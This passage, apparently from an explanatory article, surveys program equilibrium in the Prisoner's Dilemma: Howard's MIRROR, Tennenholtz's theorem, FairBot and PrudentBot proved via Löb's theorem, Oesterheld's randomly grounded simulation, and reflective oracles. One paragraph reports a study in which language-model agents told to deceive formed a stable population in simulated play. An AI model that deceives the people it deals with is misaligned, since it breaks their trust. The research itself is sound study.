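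## How programs that read each other can still play well

Later authors kept Binmore's exchange of programs but dropped the aim of predicting every opponent. They looked for programs that always reach a decision and do well against a useful range of opponents. Most of this work is about the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both players gain if their programs both cooperate.

### Cooperating with an exact copy

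In Howard's version of the game, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. His MIRROR strategy, which relies on the self-recognising program, cooperates if the opponent's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. It always halts because it only compares two finite texts.

Howard imagined a tournament in which five copies of MIRROR and five programs that always defect each play every other program once. All nine opponents defect against a program that always defects, so it scores 9 points. A MIRROR program gets 2 points from each of its four copies and 1 from each of the five defectors, for a total of 13. The program that always defects is a universal best replier in this game, but it scores less than MIRROR because MIRROR responds to its text.

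R. Preston McAfee had reached the same result in an unpublished 1984 article, which Howard discovered just before his own went to print. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues note in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that McAfee gave a formula from the theory of computable functions, while Howard wrote his program in BASIC.

Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) built a general theory on this idea. It treats the choice of a program as a move in a larger game. A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium of that game, so no player can gain by submitting a different program while the others keep theirs. Two MIRROR programs form a program equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A player who replaced MIRROR with any other program would face an opponent that defects, and would get at most 1 instead of 2.

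Tennenholtz also worked out which payoffs a program equilibrium can sustain. The players must be able to produce the payoffs with some set of mixed strategies, and each player must get at least their *threat point*, which is the lowest payoff the others can hold that player to if the player makes a best reply to whatever they do.

To sustain such payoffs, all players submit the same program. It contains everyone's agreed strategy and a punishment for each player who might deviate. If all the texts match, each program plays its owner's part of the agreement. If one player's text differs, the other programs carry out the punishment that holds that player to the threat point. These programs always halt because Tennenholtz's programming language has no loops.

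In Howard's game, the threat point is 1, so mutual cooperation qualifies. So does a lopsided agreement in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60 percent of the time. The first player averages 1.2 and the second 2.4. The theorem gives no reason to expect the fairer outcome.

It also offers nothing new in matching pennies, where each player can already secure half the wins by tossing a coin, so neither can get more than half.

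The main weakness of these programs is that a trivial change of text ends cooperation. Caspar Oesterheld, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave an example to Filan (2026) in episode 49 of the podcast AXRP. One programmer writes a program that cooperates if the texts are equal and otherwise defects. Another writes one that defects if the texts are different and otherwise cooperates. The two programs follow the same rule, but they defect against each other. Howard suggested comparing only the subroutines that play the Prisoner's Dilemma, which lets the rest of the programs differ, but the subroutines must still match exactly.

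### Proving that the opponent will cooperate

Barasz and colleagues had their program, FairBot, search for a proof instead of comparing texts. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. The proof must follow from Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, which can express statements about programs through their Gödel numbers. As long as these axioms prove nothing false, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

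Vladimir Slepnev showed that two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each needs a proof about the other's search for a proof, which looks like the old regress. His argument uses Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic. By this theorem, if Peano arithmetic can prove "if *S* is provable, then *S* is true", it can also prove *S*. Let *S* be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot.

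1. If *S* is provable, FairBot will find the proof and cooperate, so *S* will be true.
2. Step 1 follows directly from FairBot's program, so Peano arithmetic can prove it.
3. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic can therefore prove *S*.
4. Each FairBot finds a proof of *S* and cooperates.

Löb's theorem has a short proof. Take a sentence *L* that means "if *L* is provable, then *S*". Such a sentence exists for much the same reason that a program can use its own text. Suppose *L* is provable. Peano arithmetic can then prove "if *L* is provable, then *S*" and "*L* is provable", so it can prove *S*. By the theorem's assumption, *S* is then true. We have now shown "if *L* is provable, then *S*", which is *L* itself. Peano arithmetic can carry out this whole argument, so *L* is provable, and therefore *S* is too.

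FairBot as described might search forever. A practical version checks every proof up to some length *N* and defects if none of them shows that the other program will cooperate. Barasz and colleagues point out that two such programs still cooperate if *N* is large enough. Andrew Critch later proved a version of Löb's theorem for limited searches, and Oesterheld told Filan that the two programs' limits don't have to be equal.

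Since the limited version always answers, it has a diagonal opponent, which runs FairBot on the opponent's own text and does the opposite. FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that the opponent cooperates, but if FairBot cooperated, this opponent would defect. So FairBot defects and the opponent cooperates. The proof that the opponent cooperates is longer than *N*, so FairBot doesn't find it. FairBot fails to predict its opponent, yet with Howard's payoffs it gets 3 and the opponent gets 0.

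When FairBot plays a program that always cooperates, it easily proves that its opponent will cooperate, so it cooperates too and gets 2, when it could have got 3 by defecting. To exploit such programs, Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and that its opponent defects against a program that always defects.

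For the second proof, PrudentBot may assume that Peano arithmetic is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction. Suppose the opponent is FairBot, which would cooperate with an always-defecting program if it found a false proof that this program cooperates. PrudentBot has to rule this out, but Gödel showed that Peano arithmetic, if consistent, can't prove its own consistency. With the assumption, PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and copies of itself, and defects against a program that always cooperates.

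The test is still crude, because an opponent might pass it by defecting against the exact text of the always-defecting program and cooperating with every other program. PrudentBot would cooperate with that opponent and get 2, although it could safely have defected and got 3.

Exploiting a program that always cooperates isn't always wise, either. Oesterheld told Filan that a clever opponent might choose at random between such a program and others that check how programs treat the cooperator. Suppose the opponent tosses a coin to choose between an unconditional cooperator and a checker, which cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the unconditional cooperator. A program that defects against both gets 3 from the cooperator and 1 from the checker, an average of 2. A program that cooperates with the cooperator and defects against the checker gets 2 and 3, an average of 2.5.

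Barasz and colleagues quote Binmore as a forerunner, but note in a footnote that he rejected cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as irrational. His view is easy to defend if a player chooses only an action. Once FairBot has proved that its opponent will cooperate, it could gain a point by defecting. It cooperates because it is programmed to, and a program that defected at that point would have a different text, so the opponent could not have proved that it would cooperate. FairBot is a good program to submit, but it does not always choose the best available action, so it isn't the perfectly rational machine Binmore had in mind.

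Proofs may also be hard or impossible to find if the opponent is complicated, such as a large neural network. A player could instead settle for a judgement that is usually right. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well language models predict programs from their text. They asked the models whether each of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time when the researchers hid the names of the strategies, and 84 percent when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Newer models may do better. But the programs were not written to mislead the model reading them, so the test is weak evidence about opponents like the diagonal one.

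Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents based on the language model Kimi K2 write programs to play each other, then revise them over ten rounds. Before each revision, an agent could see the opponent's previous program and the results so far. The programs themselves analysed the opponent's text much more in the first round than afterwards. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, many became simple variants of *tit for tat*, which cooperates at first and then copies the opponent's previous move.

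The researchers then used the average payoffs to simulate a population in which successful kinds of agent become more common. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of agents told to cooperate was stable, but so was a population of agents told to deceive. The researchers call these outcomes approximate program equilibria. They compared only three kinds of agent, whereas Tennenholtz's definition requires that no possible program would do better.

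### Simulating with a random stop

Tit for tat also works in a game played only once, if the earlier rounds are simulated. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that cooperates immediately with some small probability ε. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program with its own text as input and copies the resulting move.

When two copies meet, each simulates the other, as Binmore's predictors did, but every call now has a probability ε of ending the chain. The probability that more than *k* calls are needed is (1 − ε)^*k*, which shrinks to zero as *k* grows, and the average number of calls is 1/ε. If ε is 0.01, the average is 100 calls, and the chance of needing more than 1,000 is about 1 in 23,000. The last program in the chain cooperates, the program that called it copies this, and so on back to the start, so both players cooperate.

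To check that this is an equilibrium, suppose that one player submits a different program, which halts and cooperates with probability *p* against Oesterheld's. The simulated copy receives the same input as the real one, so it also cooperates with probability *p*. Oesterheld's program therefore cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*p*. Howard's payoffs give a player 1 for defecting and 2 more if the opponent cooperates. The expected payoff of the player who deviated is then

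(1 − *p*) + 2[ε + (1 − ε)*p*] = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)*p*.

If ε is below 1/2, this payoff increases with *p* and reaches its maximum of 2 when *p* is 1. Always defecting earns only 1 + 2ε, or 1.02 if ε is 0.01. If ε is above 1/2, defecting earns more, because Oesterheld's program too often cooperates without checking what the other program does.

A program that never halts has no advantage either, if both players' default action is to defect. With probability ε, it faces an opponent that cooperates immediately. Otherwise, the simulation never ends and both players take their defaults. Its average payoff is again 1 + 2ε.

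Oesterheld's program uses only the opponent's move from another run, with different coin tosses, so it doesn't predict the opponent's actual move. Suppose the opponent runs Oesterheld's program and does the opposite. Let *q* be the probability that Oesterheld's program cooperates. The opponent then cooperates with probability 1 − *q*, so *q* = ε + (1 − ε)(1 − *q*), which gives *q* = 1/(2 − ε). If ε is 0.01, each player cooperates about half the time. The simulated move can differ from the real one, so no contradiction arises. The opponent averages about 1.5 points and would have scored more by cooperating.

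Unlike MIRROR, this program treats two opponents alike if they behave alike, even if their source code differs. It also works against a neural network that is too complicated for proofs, because it only has to run the network. Oesterheld told Filan that his program and the proof-based ones also cooperate with each other. But Oesterheld's program loses a little against programs that always defect, and it doesn't exploit programs that always cooperate.

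With three players, the regress returns. Each program would have to simulate the other two with probability 1 − ε, so each call would start 2(1 − ε) new calls on average. If ε is below 1/2, that average is more than one, and the simulations can multiply faster than they stop.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solved this by giving all the players the same random sequence of numbers between 0 and 1. If the first number is below ε, the program acts immediately. Otherwise, it simulates all the programs, including itself, on shorter sequences made by removing one or more numbers from the start. Each simulation therefore starts closer to the first number below ε, where they all stop. The number of simulations can be enormous, but most are duplicates, so a program can save time by storing their results. Cooper and colleagues proved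 that, with a small enough ε, such programs can sustain any achievable payoffs that give every player more than their threat point.

If the players have only private random numbers, some of these outcomes become impossible. In one example, three pirates share 30 pieces of gold, and each gets 10 if they all cooperate. A lone defector gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing. If two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9, but one lawyer can't stop a defector.

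Suppose the first pirate's program defects with probability 3/4, and makes this choice in a way that gives the same result at every step of a simulation. Each of the other two pirates then detects a defection with probability 3/4, independently of the other and of what the first pirate really does. They both hire lawyers only 9/16 of the time, so the first pirate gets 10.75 pieces on average. Cooper and colleagues showed that no other punishment would bring this average down to 10. With a shared random sequence, the other two pirates would detect the defection together and could both act on it.

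### Oracles that may answer at random

Fallenstein and colleagues kept the aim of predicting any opponent, but changed the kind of answer a player gets. A reflective oracle takes the text of a machine and a fraction *p*, and reports whether the machine outputs 1 with a probability greater than *p*. The machine may toss coins and consult the same oracle. The oracle must answer correctly unless the probability is exactly *p*, in which case it may answer at random.

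Suppose a machine asks an oracle whether the machine will output 1 with a probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. A definite answer would always be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the machine outputs 1 with a probability of exactly 1/2, so a random answer is allowed.

A player can use the oracle to choose between two actions, such as heads and tails. If all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the player describes a machine that outputs 1 with probability (*h* − *t* + 1)/2, where *h* and *t* are the expected payoffs of heads and tails. The player asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2, which is true exactly when heads is better, and plays heads if the answer is yes and tails if it is no. So the player always takes the better action, and can randomise only if both are equally good.

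If every player does this, each one's strategy is a best reply to the others', so the strategies form a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, the oracle has to make each player choose heads half the time. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players defect, as Binmore thought rational players should. Fallenstein and colleagues also proved that every Nash equilibrium of a game corresponds to some reflective oracle. So in the Battle of the Sexes, the couple's choice of evening depends on which oracle they have, and the theory doesn't determine which oracle they should have.

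The proof uses a fixed-point theorem to show that a consistent set of answers exists, but it does not give a program that produces them all. For some finite lists of questions, one can calculate the answers by finding a Nash equilibrium of a suitable game.

No ordinary program can do everything a reflective oracle does, even if it tosses coins. Since the program's text would be available, we could build a machine that estimates how likely the program is to answer yes to a question about the machine, and then makes the likelier answer wrong, as Moriarty's machine did with Holmes's. The machine can't do this to a reflective oracle, which has no program text to read. It can only ask the oracle questions, and no number of random answers guarantees an accurate estimate of the probability behind them.
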